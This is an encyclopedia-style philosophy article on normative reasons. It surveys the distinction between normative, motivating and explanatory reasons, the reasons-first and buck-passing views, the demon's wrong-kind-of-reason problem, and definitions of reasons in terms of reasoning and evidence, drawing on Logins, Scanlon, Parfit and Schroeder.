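# Normative Reasons and Rational Choice

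## What a normative reason is

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. In philosophy, an attitude is a state of mind about something, such as a belief, a desire, a hope, a fear or gratitude. A fuel gauge close to empty is a reason for a driver to stop at the petrol station, and your partner's car in the driveway is a reason to believe that your partner is at home. Reasons can also count against something, as a friend's dislike of pistachio ice cream counts against buying her some.

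Philosophers use the notion of a normative reason in ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of action. It also bears on the theory of rational choice, the formal study of how an agent should pick among options. An option is one of the mutually exclusive things an agent could do or believe in a situation. In the *Introduction* to *Normative Reasons*, Artūrs Logins (2022) gives the example of choosing whether to take his work on holiday. He would make progress with a manuscript, which counts in favour of taking it, but he would miss time with his family, which counts against.

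The English word "reason" has other uses. Without an article, it often means the faculty of thinking, which people contrast with passion. With an article, it can mean at least three things, only one of which is a normative reason. As Logins notes in the chapter *Stage Setting* (2022), grammar gives a rough clue: "a reason to" followed by a verb usually signals a normative reason, while "her reason for" and "the reason why" usually signal something else.

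### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, the minister in charge of a country's finances, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity among children, and that is a normative reason to introduce it. If the Chancellor is honest and acts with children's health in mind, the same fact is also her motivating reason, the consideration for which she acts. It is also an explanatory reason, because it helps explain why the country now has the tax. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why someone acted or holds an attitude, whether or not it was their own reason.

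A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. The benefit to the company motivates her and explains what she did, but it is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to bring in the tax. Whether the money gives her some reason as a private person is a separate question. The effect on children's health still counts in favour of the tax, even though she does not act on it.

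A normative reason can exist without motivating anyone. When a pedestrian steps into the road, a driver has a reason to turn the wheel whether or not the driver does so, as a review of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work in The New York Review of Books points out. Derek Parfit described a case in which someone jumps into a canal, wrongly thinking that there is reason to jump and not noticing that the canal is frozen. As Parfit (1997) put it in *Reasons and motivation*, the jumper has a motivating reason but no normative reason to jump. The ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate the jumper, who doesn't know about it.

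In ordinary talk, calling something "her reason" does not imply endorsing it. Allan Gibbard gives the example of a woman whose reason for taking up smoking was that it would freak out her parents. One can report this without thinking it is any reason at all to smoke.

Motivating and explanatory reasons are harder to distinguish, because the consideration someone acts on usually helps to explain the action. They clearly differ when nobody acts on the explanatory reason. Heavy traffic may explain why a guest was late, but the guest did not choose to be late because of it. They also differ in the case of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly thinks she has been unfaithful. He acts on her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believes in it is what explains the killing. Nothing in the situation is a normative reason for the murder.

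Logins adds the case of a biased hirer who selects candidate A on the ground that A has all the skills for the job. A does have them, and this counts in favour of hiring A. But candidate B is equally skilful, and the hirer's implicit bias against B decides the matter, though the hirer would hardly accept that bias as a reason for the choice. The normative and the motivating reason coincide here, but Logins says that they arguably do nothing to explain the result. The hedge is fair, because A's skills presumably explain why the hirer considered A, even if they cannot explain why the hirer chose A over B.

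Some people also seem to act for no reason, like a man who grows a beard on a whim, although there are presumably reasons why he does so. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have argued that people can act for reasons without deliberating first. If so, the man may have had a reason he never thought about, which somewhat weakens the example. Logins leaves the question open. His book needs only the contrast between normative and motivating reasons, which almost everyone in the field accepts.

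The same consideration can be a reason of more than one of these three kinds. On an influential view held by Jonathan Dancy and others, "normative" and "motivating" mark different questions about a consideration, namely whether it favours the action and whether the agent acted on it. In the case of the honest Chancellor, one fact both favours the action and is what she acts on. Another view treats normative and motivating reasons as different types of thing, with normative reasons in the world and motivating reasons in the agent's mind. That view has trouble with the honest Chancellor, because she seems to act on the tax's effect on children and not on a state of her own mind. In the literature, "reason" without an adjective usually means the normative kind.

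### A fact, an agent and a response

Counting in favour is a relation with at least three parts: the fact that does the favouring, the agent for whom it is a reason, and the response it favours, which may be an action or an attitude. If Ann has a headache, that fact is a reason for Ben to offer her an aspirin. If he does, his offer is a reason for Ann to feel grateful, and the fact that aspirin normally relieves headaches is a reason for both of them to believe that hers will soon pass. (The example is from Jonas Olson's *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, with names added.) Scanlon includes the circumstances as a fourth part and writes the relation as R(*p*, *x*, *c*, *a*), meaning that the fact *p* is a reason for agent *x*, in conditions *c*, to do or to hold *a*.

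John Broome, in *Giving reasons and given reasons*, uses the example of a criminal called Alex to show why an account of reasons needs a separate place for the agent. Alex has committed a crime, so there is a reason in favour of Alex's going to prison. But many people would deny that Alex has a reason to go. Perhaps the reason belongs to the judicial system, which is responsible for getting Alex into prison. Broome calls the link between a reason and the agent it belongs to "ownership". The sentence "there is a reason for Alex to go to prison" obscures this link, because "for" can introduce either what the reason favours or whose reason it is. Thomas Nagel once argued that every reason belongs to everyone, which would mean that Alex does have a reason to go to prison. Broome does not dispute this, but sets it aside to make the distinction visible. Owning a reason is also different from knowing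 about it, since Alex may know about the crime and still not own the reason for the punishment.

In everyday speech, almost anything can be called a reason. People cite the weather (an event or condition), a birthday (a date) or a wish to see red squirrels (a state of mind) as a reason to visit the Isle of Wight. But each of these can be restated with a "that" clause: that the weather will be nice, that it is your birthday, that you want to see squirrels. Olson likewise treats "the pleasantness of the resort" as short for the fact that the resort is pleasant. These paraphrases show that we can always describe reasons as facts, but not that we must. The view gets more support from the point that only what is the case can favour an action. If the weather on Sunday will be foul, it does not support a visit that day, however confidently the visitor expects sunshine. For this reason most philosophers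 hold that normative reasons are facts.

The point is harder to apply to motivating reasons, as Othello's case shows. Some philosophers say that his reason for acting was a false proposition. Others reply that he had only an apparent reason, and they can point out that it sounds odd to say "his reason was that she was unfaithful, but she wasn't". To cover similar cases, in which people act sensibly on false beliefs, many writers recognise subjective reasons, which depend on how things appear to the agent, alongside the objective reasons that the facts give.

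Philosophers dispute whether a fact is a true proposition or the piece of the world that makes the proposition true. Olson thinks, plausibly, that the answer makes little difference to the theory of reasons. They also differ over how to describe the relation between facts and reasons. Parfit preferred to say that facts *give* us reasons, where most others say that facts *are* reasons, though he thought the two meant the same thing. Broome objects that what gives and what is given must be distinct, so Parfit needs to explain what facts give us. The most likely candidate is a kind of normative push towards the action, but Broome is wary of assuming that such pushes exist. The usual wording avoids this difficulty because it treats the fact itself as the reason.

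It leaves open the harder question of how an ordinary fact, such as the fact that Ann has a headache, comes to count in favour of anything.

### What reasons are for

A reason typically counts only to some extent, and other considerations can outweigh it. Philosophers call such a reason *pro tanto*, Latin for "to that extent". For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a pro tanto reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone in the room is a pro tanto reason to keep quiet. Even if the second reason outweighs the first, the joke is still funny, and that still counts in favor of telling it. Having a reason to do something is therefore different from it being the case that one ought to do it. People usually have some reason to do what they ought not to do, since most bad options have something in their favor.

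Reasons help determine an action's deontic status, the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry's term for whether it is permissible, required or forbidden. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, the speaker ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, the speaker may tell it but does not have to. In this deontic role, reasons explain why an action has the status it does, even if nobody ever thinks the matter through.

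Normative reasons also have a deliberative role, because an agent should consider them when working out what to do. A considerate speaker deciding whether to tell a joke takes into account both the fun and the embarrassment. If the speaker deliberates well and stays silent because the joke would hurt someone, the normative reason has become a motivating one. This could not easily happen if normative reasons were not something people can act on.

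Logins draws much the same contrast when he asks why people care about reasons. Reasons help people figure out what to do or think, and understand why they should do or think it. The friend's dislike of pistachio can help someone undecided at the ice-cream counter decide what to buy, and it can help someone who already knows not to buy pistachio understand why.

Accounts of normative reasons differ in what they treat as basic. Broome starts with what someone ought to do, and treats a reason as a consideration that plays the "for" part in explaining it. Others start with deliberation, and identify reasons with the premises of good reasoning or with whatever would move an agent who reasoned soundly. A third group starts with ends, and ties reasons either to the ends an agent desires or to the ends worth having. Scanlon and Parfit doubt that any informative definition is possible.

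An account that starts from one role still has to explain the other, and much of the criticism concerns whether it can. It should also cover both attitudes and actions. The fact that an election is coming may be a reason both to register to vote and to fear that things will get worse, and it seems to favour the action and the fear in the same way. If a definition fits only actions, this similarity would have to be a coincidence.

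### How reasons became a central topic

Logins gives an admittedly rough recent history in three episodes. In the first, followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein such as Elizabeth Anscombe and A. I. Melden argued that reasons are not causes. Their opponents held that any scientific explanation, even of human behaviour, must cite causes and general laws. The Wittgensteinians replied that people know their own reasons without observing themselves, whereas they discover causes by repeated observation. They added that one cannot grasp what an action is without the idea of a reason. Matthieu Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, warns that Wittgenstein's own arguments differed from these, and that he was closer to the other side than the usual story suggests. Donald Davidson turned the debate around in 1963. He held that the reason for which someone acts is a pair of mental states, such as a desire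 for a beer and a belief that there is one in the fridge, and that this pair causes the action. His main argument is still hard to answer. A person can have two reasons to vacuum the house early, a lack of time later and a wish to annoy the neighbour, and yet act on only one of them. If that reason did not cause the action, it is unclear what made it the one the person acted on.

Both sides in that quarrel were concerned with motivating reasons. In the third episode, from the 1990s on, philosophers turned to reasons *to* act. In *what we owe each other*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Scanlon recalls that the metaethics (the study of what moral judgments mean and whether anything makes them true) he first met in the early 1960s dealt mainly with how a moral judgment could motivate anyone. He, Parfit and John Skorupski took reasons to be facts, rather than the mental states Davidson had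 proposed. On their view, a fire in a building is a reason for everyone inside to leave, whatever they want or believe. Scanlon and Parfit also proposed to explain goodness, rightness and the other normative notions in terms of reasons.

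## Whether reasons are the basic normative notion

Philosophers now call Scanlon and Parfit's proposal the reasons-first view. On this view, reasons explain every other normative notion, and no other normative notion explains reasons. What someone ought to do is what they have most reason to do. Something is good if there is sufficient reason to value it, and a person is admirable if there is sufficient reason to admire them. Reasons for a response are sufficient when they weigh at least as much as the reasons against it. Skorupski and Mark Schroeder are the other best-known defenders. As Schroeder (2022) put it in *Précis of Reasons First*, the reason relation has priority "over every other normative property and relation". The book he was summarising asks what the theory of knowledge could gain from this idea, but does not argue for the idea itself.

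The view that reasons are the basic normative notion leaves open whether something *non-normative* explains them. Scanlon and Parfit think nothing does. Schroeder thinks reasons come first among normative notions but reduce to facts about what an agent desires and what would promote it.

### The argument from competition

The main argument goes back to the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 that different factors compete to determine what we ought to do. If the only relevant fact about a statement is that it is a lie, one ought not to make it. If the lie would also save a friend's life, one ought to make it, because the reason for lying outweighs the reason against. The argument holds that the best explanation of this change is that what one ought to do is simply the result of competition between reasons, so reasons must come before oughts in the order of explanation.

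*Value and the Right Kind of Reason* (Schroeder 2008) extends the argument to admiration. If Mary is more steadfast than Claire, and nothing else is relevant, it is fitting to admire Mary more. But if Claire is far more accomplished, it may be fitting to admire Claire more. Whom it is fitting to admire more thus also seems to depend on the balance of reasons.

This is a good argument for putting reasons before oughts, but that is only part of the reasons-first view. Someone who thinks a reason is whatever helps explain why an action would be good can accept everything Ross said about lying, and agree that reasons come before oughts, while holding that goodness comes before reasons.

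Logins finds two further arguments in the literature for treating reasons as basic. The first is that nobody has managed to define a reason informatively. Scanlon wrote that every attempt led him back to "a consideration that counts in favor of it", and John Brunero has argued at length against the most promising definitions. This gives the view some support, but a new definition could remove that support, and Logins offers one of his own.

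The other argument is that if reasons explain what is right, good and rational, we can see what these notions have in common. Parfit also thought that disputes about the nature of morality become clearer when philosophers frame them as disputes about reasons in general. Logins replies that a theory that explains reasons in terms of a normative notion we already accept would be simpler, since it would not need reasons as an extra basic notion. But it would be simpler only if the reasons-first theorist fails to explain that other notion in terms of reasons. If both explanations work, the theories are equally simple, because each has one basic notion.

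### The buck-passing account of value

The most closely studied test of the view is whether reasons can explain value. G. E. Moore held in 1903 that goodness is basic and that nothing else explains it. Scanlon proposed instead that for a thing to be good is for it to have *other* properties that provide reasons to respond to it favourably. This is called the buck-passing account of value because it shifts the role of providing reasons from goodness to those other properties.

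Scanlon's account of value belongs to an older family of theories, going back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889, on which a good thing is a fitting object of a favourable attitude. Scanlon's version replaces fittingness with reasons.

McHugh and Way set out the attractions of the buck-passing account in *Fittingness First* before arguing against it. If a scientific discovery sheds light on the causes of cancer, that is a reason to applaud it. The further fact that the discovery is good does not seem to strengthen the case for applauding it. According to the account, this is because the discovery's goodness just consists in there being reasons like the one about cancer, so counting its goodness as well would count those reasons twice.

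The buck-passing account also answers a complaint by Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that things are only ever good in some particular way, such as good to eat or good for Alfred, and that it makes no sense to call something just plain good. A buck-passer can say that calling something just plain good means there is sufficient reason for anyone to value it for its own sake. This explanation relies on the notions of reasons and valuing, which Thomson did not claim to find unintelligible.

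Scanlon suggested that goodness gives no reason at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* points out that a buck-passer need not agree, because goodness could be a derivative reason, one that adds no weight to the reasons it derives from.

### The demon

In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) imagine an evil demon who will punish you severely unless you admire him. The threat seems to be an excellent reason to admire the demon, but it does not make him admirable. This is the best-known example of the wrong kind of reason problem. A wrong kind of reason seems to favour an attitude without showing that the attitude fits its object.

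The problem also arises in ordinary cases, without demons. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson describe a rich, generous but touchy friend who will give you less if he suspects you of envying him. That gives you a good reason not to envy him, but his possessions are no less enviable. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, faces a similar difficulty. People who pursue nothing but pleasure tend to get less of it, so the hedonist may have reason to value knowledge or freedom for its own sake while denying that either is good for its own sake.

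Logins turns the demon case into a dilemma for the reasons-first view. Suppose first that its defenders take the phrase "counts in favour" at face value:

1. A reason for a response is a consideration that counts in favour of it.
2. The threat counts in favour of admiring the demon, so it is a reason to admire him.
3. Given what is at stake, it is a sufficient reason.
4. If being admirable consists in there being sufficient reason to admire someone, the demon is admirable.
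5. The demon is not admirable.

Since nobody disputes the last step, reasons to admire do not explain who is admirable, and reasons are not first.

Defenders of the view might instead distinguish the threat from the reasons that do bear on whether someone is admirable, but then they have to say what the difference is. If they don't, the distinction is arbitrary, because its only purpose is to avoid the counterexample. If they say that the right reasons are the ones that make admiration correct or fitting, they are using another normative notion to explain admirability. If they give some other substantial account, they are saying more about reasons than that they count in favour of things, and the usual version of the view holds that nothing more can be said.

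The last step is the weakest. The reasons-first view rules out explaining reasons in terms of other normative notions, so drawing the distinction in purely non-normative terms would be consistent with it. We can also sort things into kinds without being able to define the category they all belong to. The dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for Scanlon and Parfit, who say so little about reasons, than for Schroeder.

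### Denying that the threat is a reason to admire

Parfit and Gibbard would reject the second step. On their view, the threat is a reason to *want* to admire the demon, or to make yourself admire him, but not a reason to admire him. Parfit imagines knowing that he will be tortured tomorrow. It might be better for him if he wanted to be tortured, since he could then look forward to it. That might make it rational to make himself want this, but the desire would still be irrational. Similarly, if someone pays you to have a headache, you have a reason to bring one on, but it would be odd to call the money a reason *for* the headache.

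Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that the demon's reward gives you reason only to want to admire him, since the demon rewards admiration, not the wish to admire. If the good effects of an action can be reasons to do it, they see no cause to treat attitudes differently. In their view, you have reason to want to admire the demon *because* you have reason to admire him.

One possible answer is that something can be a reason for a response only if you could respond that way on that basis. People can easily act to get a reward, but they find it much harder to admire someone to get one. McHugh and Way reply that such a strong condition needs an explanation, and that those who take reasons as absolutely basic have nothing to explain it with. This seems to me the more serious objection.

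Logins adds that the reasons-first view relies on our firm intuitive grasp of what counts in favour of what, and that this grasp cannot be that firm if we are wrong about threats. But people can understand a notion well and still misapply it in confusing cases, and admiring someone is easy to confuse with wanting to admire them.

### Separating the right reasons from the wrong ones

Other defenders accept that the threat is a reason to admire the demon but revise the fourth step. On their version, someone is admirable if there is sufficient reason *of the right kind* to admire them. A popular proposal is that the right kind are object-given reasons, which come from the thing admired, rather than state-given reasons, which come from the benefits of admiring it.

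Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen show that this contrast is hard to draw. If admiring the demon would save you, the demon has the property of being such that admiring him would save you. Even if that property is artificial, the demon's disposition to punish people who do not admire him is a real feature of him. They prefer the idea that a reason of the right kind also appears within the attitude, as when someone admires a woman *for* her courage. But they find that this idea fails in special cases, and that repairing it makes the analysis less general.

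Schroeder looks for a solution that covers activities as well as attitudes. A millionaire might pay you to leave one rope lying across another, but that would not make it a correct way to tie a knot. Schroeder proposes that the right kind of reasons for an activity are those that everyone engaged in it necessarily shares, just because they are engaged in it. Anyone tying a knot is trying to make the ropes hold together, and so has reason to avoid methods that don't. The millionaire's offer gives a reason only to the person who receives it. Moral reasons not to laugh at a cruel joke apply to everyone, but not because they are engaged in being amused, so those reasons do not affect how funny the joke is.

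This distinction is drawn only in terms of reasons and activities, so it adds no other basic normative notion. It is harder to apply to admiration. Schroeder suggests that admiring people motivates us to emulate them, so everyone who admires people has a reason to admire only those whom it would not be a bad idea to emulate. But if a demon rewarded people for emulating him, emulating him would be a good idea, and he would still not be admirable. Schroeder also suggests that admiration represents people as being a certain way, and that we have reason to avoid false representations. This avoids the problem of the demon who rewards emulation, but it requires an account of how admiration represents people that goes beyond "as admirable".

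In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, Schroeder later conceded a weakness in the knot example. Tying a knot badly for ten dollars is not hard and need not be irrational, whereas forming a belief or an intention for a reward is hard. He also argues that the contrast between object-given and state-given reasons fails even for intentions. Suppose you are deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow and expect to learn more before you have to choose. This is a good reason not to form an intention yet, but it is not a reason for or against driving. *How Reasons Bear on Intentions* (2013) disputes the example, drawing on Anscombe's account of practical reasoning. Schroeder has more recently held that the nature of each attitude determines which reasons are of the right kind for it. Whether reasons remain the basic normative notion on this view depends on whether one can describe the nature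 of admiration without saying when admiration is correct.

Howard raises a different difficulty in *Ambidextrous Reasons*, arguing that a single fact can provide both a right and a wrong kind of reason for the same attitude. For example, if patients who believe they will recover usually do, that fact may be both evidence for a patient's belief that she will recover and an incentive to keep believing it. If the reason is identical to the fact, no distinction can include the right reason and exclude the wrong one. Howard suggests that defenders of the reasons-first view give up the common assumption that reasons are identical to facts and say instead that facts constitute reasons, much as clay constitutes a statue.

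### Starting from fittingness or value

McHugh and Way reject the fourth step. They take fittingness as basic. An attitude is fitting if its object merits it. A belief is fitting if it is true, and admiration is fitting if the person has enough of certain features, such as humility and concern for others. The demon lacks these features, however terrible his threats. On this account, something is good if it is fitting to value it. The account preserves the buck-passers' answer to Thomson and extends just as easily to the admirable and the amusing.

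To recover the links between value and reasons, McHugh and Way also explain reasons in terms of fittingness. Roughly, a reason is a premise of good reasoning that starts from fitting responses, and good reasoning normally leads from fitting responses to further fitting ones. This gives them grounds to deny that the demon's threat is a reason to admire him, because reasoning from a belief in the threat to admiration would not normally lead to a fitting attitude.

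Schroeder objects that a theory should explain why threats do not affect a certain notion, as well as name the notion. Some such notion must exist, since everyone needs one to explain what "admirable" means. Nye, in *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, likewise asks what distinguishes the considerations that bear on fittingness. Schroeder answers that fittingness results from competing reasons, as in the case of Mary and Claire.

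McHugh and Way can reply that steadfastness and accomplishment themselves compete, and that the nature of admiration determines how much each contributes. Their opponents will say that contributing in this way is just what it is to be a reason to admire Mary. The example does not settle which description is more basic. McHugh and Way also acknowledge that fittingness is not obviously less mysterious than Moore's goodness.

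A follower of Moore would also reject the fourth step, but would treat value as basic. This agrees with the common-sense thought that it is fitting to value something *because* it is valuable, whereas buck-passing and fittingness-first theories both reverse that order of explanation. The Moorean can easily describe the demon case by saying that admiring the demon would have good effects, but he is not good. However, the goodness of the cancer discovery then becomes a further property, distinct from the reasons to applaud it, and the Moorean needs some other explanation of why it adds no weight to those reasons.

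## Reasons defined by reasoning, evidence or explanation

The reasons-first view does not define reasons in other normative terms. Philosophers who want such a definition usually start from one of the two roles of reasons. Definitions in terms of reasoning or evidence start from the role of reasons in deliberation, while definitions in terms of explanation start from their role in settling what one ought to do. The subtitle of Logins's *Normative Reasons*, *Between Reasoning and Explanation*, refers to this split.

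Writers on these definitions use "F" for whatever a reason supports. F-ing may be catching a bus, believing a rumour or fearing a dog.

### Premises of good reasoning

Suppose you intend to be at a friend's house by seven, and only the 6.30 bus will get you there in time, so you decide to take it. The fact about the bus is a premise in your reasoning, so it is your motivating reason. It also seems to be a good reason, since a colleague who knew your plans could hardly criticise you for acting on it. Logins (2022), in *The Reasoning View*, uses this example to introduce a definition that connects good reasons with motivating reasons. On the Reasoning view, *r* is a reason for someone to F if and only if *r* is the content of a premise in good reasoning towards F-ing that is open to that person.

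"Reasoning" here covers any step from some attitudes to a further attitude or action based on them, so moving from a belief about a dog's teeth to fear of the dog counts. A fact can be a reason for you even if you never reason from it. For example, if you have never seen the timetable, the fact about the bus is still a reason for you, because you could reason well from it if you believed it.

The word "good" is the normative part of the definition, and defenders of the view interpret it differently. Kieran Setiya applies it to dispositions of practical thought. On his version, a fact is a reason for you to act if you have a set of psychological states, none of them false beliefs, and the disposition to be moved to act by those states together with a belief in the fact is a good one. As the previous section described, McHugh and Way explain good reasoning in terms of fittingness, and they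 require the premises to be fitting too. Samuel Asarnow appeals to the norms of practical reasoning and adds that nothing may defeat the step.

These extra conditions are meant to exclude evil projects. A villain who wants to end human life and knows that only a nuclear war would do it can reason his way to starting one by the same pattern that took you to the bus. For McHugh and Way, the villain's desire is not fitting, so his reasoning starts from a bad premise. For Asarnow, the moral prohibition defeats the step. Setiya's formula excludes only false beliefs, which the villain doesn't have, so Setiya has to find the fault in the villain's disposition.

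The best argument for the Reasoning view is that it makes the link between normative and motivating reasons easy to understand. A normative reason is something one could reason from, and it becomes a motivating reason when one does. The view also explains why someone can have a reason to want to be taller but not a reason to be taller. On this view, reasons are premises, and no reasoning ends in being taller.

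An early objection was that the view leaves no room for outweighed reasons. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you become the only witness to a serious accident. You ought to stay and help, but your promise is still some reason to go to the café, which is why you owe your friend an explanation later. Yet no good reasoning from everything you now know would lead you to leave the injured.

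Setiya answers that a reason only has to *move* a good reasoner to some degree, and that stronger reasons move a good reasoner more. This works less well for belief. If detectives are already certain that a suspect is guilty, finding her fingerprints on the weapon gives them a further reason to believe it but can't make them more confident. Matthew Silverstein also doubts that someone who sees the injured people has to feel even a slight pull towards the café.

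Most recent defenders prefer to say that good reasoning can be defeasible, meaning that further premises can spoil it. It is reasonable to infer from Tweety's being a bird that Tweety can fly, until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. Way uses this idea to define what it is for one piece of reasoning to defeat another. The reasoning from the accident to staying remains good when we add the premises about the promise, but adding the premises about the accident spoils the reasoning from the promise to leaving. The promise is still a reason because it is a premise in a good pattern of reasoning, even though that pattern is defeated in this situation. Logins accepts this answer, although it offers no further explanation of why one pattern survives and the other doesn't.

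### Too many premises

Jonathan Dancy raised a different problem with a piece of reasoning about a promise:

1. I promised to do it.
2. Nobody forced me to make the promise.
3. I can do it.
4. Nothing weighs more heavily against doing it.
5. So I do it.

Dancy holds that only the promise counts in favour of acting. The absence of force and the ability to act are *enabling conditions*, which are not reasons themselves but allow the promise to be one. The fourth premise enables the step from the promise to the action. But all four are premises in good reasoning, so on the Reasoning view all four are reasons.

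Setiya accepts that these premises are reasons. He thinks people seldom mention their ability to act because every reason to act presupposes it, and seldom mention the absence of force because force is rare. Someone who had been bullied into several promises could sensibly give the fact that she made this one freely as a reason to keep it. The fourth premise looks absurd as a reason only if it strengthens the case for acting, and Setiya denies that reasons always add up.

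Logins tests the first part of this reply by comparing it with an ordinary case of suggesting something without saying it. If I tell you that your keys are somewhere in the apartment, I suggest that I don't know exactly where, but I can cancel the suggestion by adding that I do. If "I am able to meet you" sounds odd as a reason only because it suggests that the speaker has no better reason, adding a better one should remove the oddness. But "I promised to meet you, which is a reason to do it, and so is the fact that I can" still sounds wrong.

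This defeats one explanation of the oddness that Logins constructs on Setiya's behalf. Setiya could say instead that hearers already take the ability for granted, so mentioning it is pointless whatever else one says. That would explain why the oddness persists in Logins's sentence and why it fades when the ability is in doubt. Daniel Fogal, who doesn't hold the Reasoning view, notes that people cite an ability as a reason in many contexts. So the enabling conditions make the view less natural but do not refute it.

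The fact that you *have* a reason to do something raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a trustworthy neighbour rings to say that you have a strong reason to go home, and then the line goes dead. You can reason well from what she told you to going home, so on the Reasoning view, the fact that you have a reason to go is a reason to go. But if you later learn that a pipe has burst in your kitchen, it would be strange to count both the burst pipe and the fact that you have a reason as separate reasons to go.

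A defender can borrow an answer from the debate about goodness and say that the second reason is derivative, so it adds no weight to the first. That answer seems acceptable here, but less acceptable when the premise is mere evidence about what one ought to do. Dancy pointed out that on an early version of the view, in Joseph Raz's work, conclusive evidence that you ought to act would be a reason to act. Broome's example is an extremely reliable newspaper that reports that a minister ought to resign. The article may prove that she ought to, but her reason to resign is presumably whatever she did.

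### The unnoticed fire and the surprise party

The objections so far are that the Reasoning view allows too many reasons. Logins thinks the reasons it excludes are a more serious problem. His main example is the fact that the building is on fire but John does not believe that it is. This seems to be a reason for John to check the building. But John cannot reason from this fact, because he cannot have a true belief in it. If he believed that the building was on fire, it would no longer be true that he didn't. Such considerations are called Moore-paradoxical, after G. E. Moore. McHugh and Way require true beliefs as premises, so on their definition this fact is not a reason for John to do anything.

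A second example has the same effect. Someone has just taken a drug that erased her memory of the last five minutes. That is a reason for her to suspend judgment about what she did in those minutes. But that includes suspending judgment about whether she took the drug, which she can't do on the basis of a belief that she took it.

Hille Paakkunainen has suggested that in such cases the reason is some nearby fact that the agent can reason from. In John's case, that fact might be that the building is on fire, or that it may well be. Logins objects that a fire is a reason to run or to phone the fire brigade, and that John should *check* only because of his ignorance. This seems right about the first suggestion but less clear about the second. If John has smelt smoke, the building may well be on fire for all he knows, and that favours checking. Logins's example is strongest if John has had no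 hint of a fire.

Paakkunainen also suggests that such facts explain why an action would be good for the agent, without being reasons for the agent to do it. Logins replies that this introduces a new category of considerations that count in favour of an action but aren't reasons, when it would be simpler to call them reasons.

The surprise party is an older and more familiar example. Beth loves surprise parties, and one is waiting for her at home at five. That looks like an excellent reason for her to go home. But if she found out about it, the surprise would be gone and the party would be a disaster, so she can never go home *because* there is a surprise party.

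Setiya and several others deny that the party is a reason for Beth. They rely on a principle that Way and Daniel Whiting call the Response Constraint: a fact is a reason for you to F only if you are able to F for that reason. Its defenders think that reasons guide people, so a fact that cannot guide you cannot count in favor of your doing anything. But suppose one of Beth's friends tells her, "There is a very good reason for you to be home by five, but I can't say what it is." The friend seems to be telling the truth, and what she can't reveal is the party. Defenders of the constraint would have to say that the real reason is something Beth could know, perhaps that she will enjoy herself, but the friend could have told her that.

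Way and Whiting respond by loosening the constraint. Andy Murray keeps his general ability to serve at tennis while he is sitting on a plane, where he can't use it. Beth may likewise have a general ability to go where a pleasant surprise awaits, even though the circumstances stop her from using it this time. They treat a case of Mark Schroeder's the same way. Joel's whole life is in Los Angeles, but the only place that sells his favourite ice cream is in Madison, Wisconsin. The ice cream is a tiny reason to move there. Joel cares too much about everything else to act on it, but he has the general ability to do so.

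This is plausible for Joel. For Beth, Logins doubts that a general ability to respond to surprises is an ability to respond to the fact that there is a surprise party for *her*. The unnoticed fire is an even harder case, because nobody has even a general ability to reason, "There is a fire that I don't know about, so I'll check for one."

Logins also questions whether reasons must guide people at all. He draws on Timothy Williamson's argument that, for any condition, a person can sometimes be in it without being able to know it. If people must know about a reason to act on it, then no reason can guide them every time it applies. This argument isn't enough for Logins, because a reason that guides people only sometimes still meets the Response Constraint on those occasions, whereas Beth's party can't guide her even once. Cases like Beth's support Logins better, because they are so numerous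 and ordinary that it is hard to justify dismissing them all.

### Evidence that one ought

The Evidence view also starts from deliberation. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star wanted an account of reasons that was both informative and unified, and complained that rival accounts were at most one of these. They propose that a reason to F is evidence that one ought to F, where F-ing may be an action or a belief. They first defend this as a necessary equivalence, then argue that the two properties are identical because identity best explains why they go together.

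In *The Evidence View*, Logins (2022) counts a fact as evidence for a claim if relevantly similar facts reliably indicate relevantly similar claims. For example, a phone book that misprints John's number still gives evidence about his number if it gives other people's numbers correctly. The strength of evidence depends on how much it raises the probability of the claim.

The view is attractive mainly because it explains a lot with few assumptions. Reasons to believe something are usually evidence for it, so if reasons to act are also evidence, both sorts of reasons belong to one kind. Evidence varies in strength, which would explain why reasons do too. The view also fits ordinary cases. If a friend's foot is trapped under a car wheel, the friend's pain is a reason to help and also good evidence that you ought to. An earlier promise to meet someone else for a philosophical conversation is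 a weaker reason to leave, and weaker evidence that you ought to. Finally, people deliberate to find out what they ought to do, and they need evidence to find that out.

On Kearns and Star's definition, evidence *E* for a claim outweighs evidence *E\** against it if *E* makes the claim more probable than *E\** makes its negation. Suppose it is already 90 per cent probable that you ought to go. *E* alone would raise this to 91 per cent, and *E\** alone would lower it to 40 per cent, making it 60 per cent probable that you ought not to go. Since 91 is greater than 60, *E* outweighs *E\** on this definition, even though *E\** changes the probability far more. Comparing how far each piece of evidence shifts the odds avoids this result and stays close to their view.

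The counterexamples are harder to answer. Brunero, in *Reasons, Evidence, and Explanations*, argues that the equivalence fails in both directions. Most of the cases in the literature are of evidence that doesn't seem to be a reason. For example, if a reliable newspaper reports that people are starving, the report is evidence that you ought to send money to a charity, but the starvation, rather than the report, seems to count in favour of sending it.

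Kearns and Star reply that we hesitate to call the report a reason only because newspapers can be wrong. If that disqualified the report, they add, it would also disqualify the starvation, since in some remote possibility starving might be pleasant. John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor tested this diagnosis with a case where error is impossible. A hermit on the other side of the world knows that your apple is poisonous. Nobody can know something false, so the hermit's knowledge guarantees that the apple is poisonous. Yet it sounds wrong to call the hermit's knowledge a reason for you not to eat it. The newspaper's fallibility therefore does not explain our hesitation.

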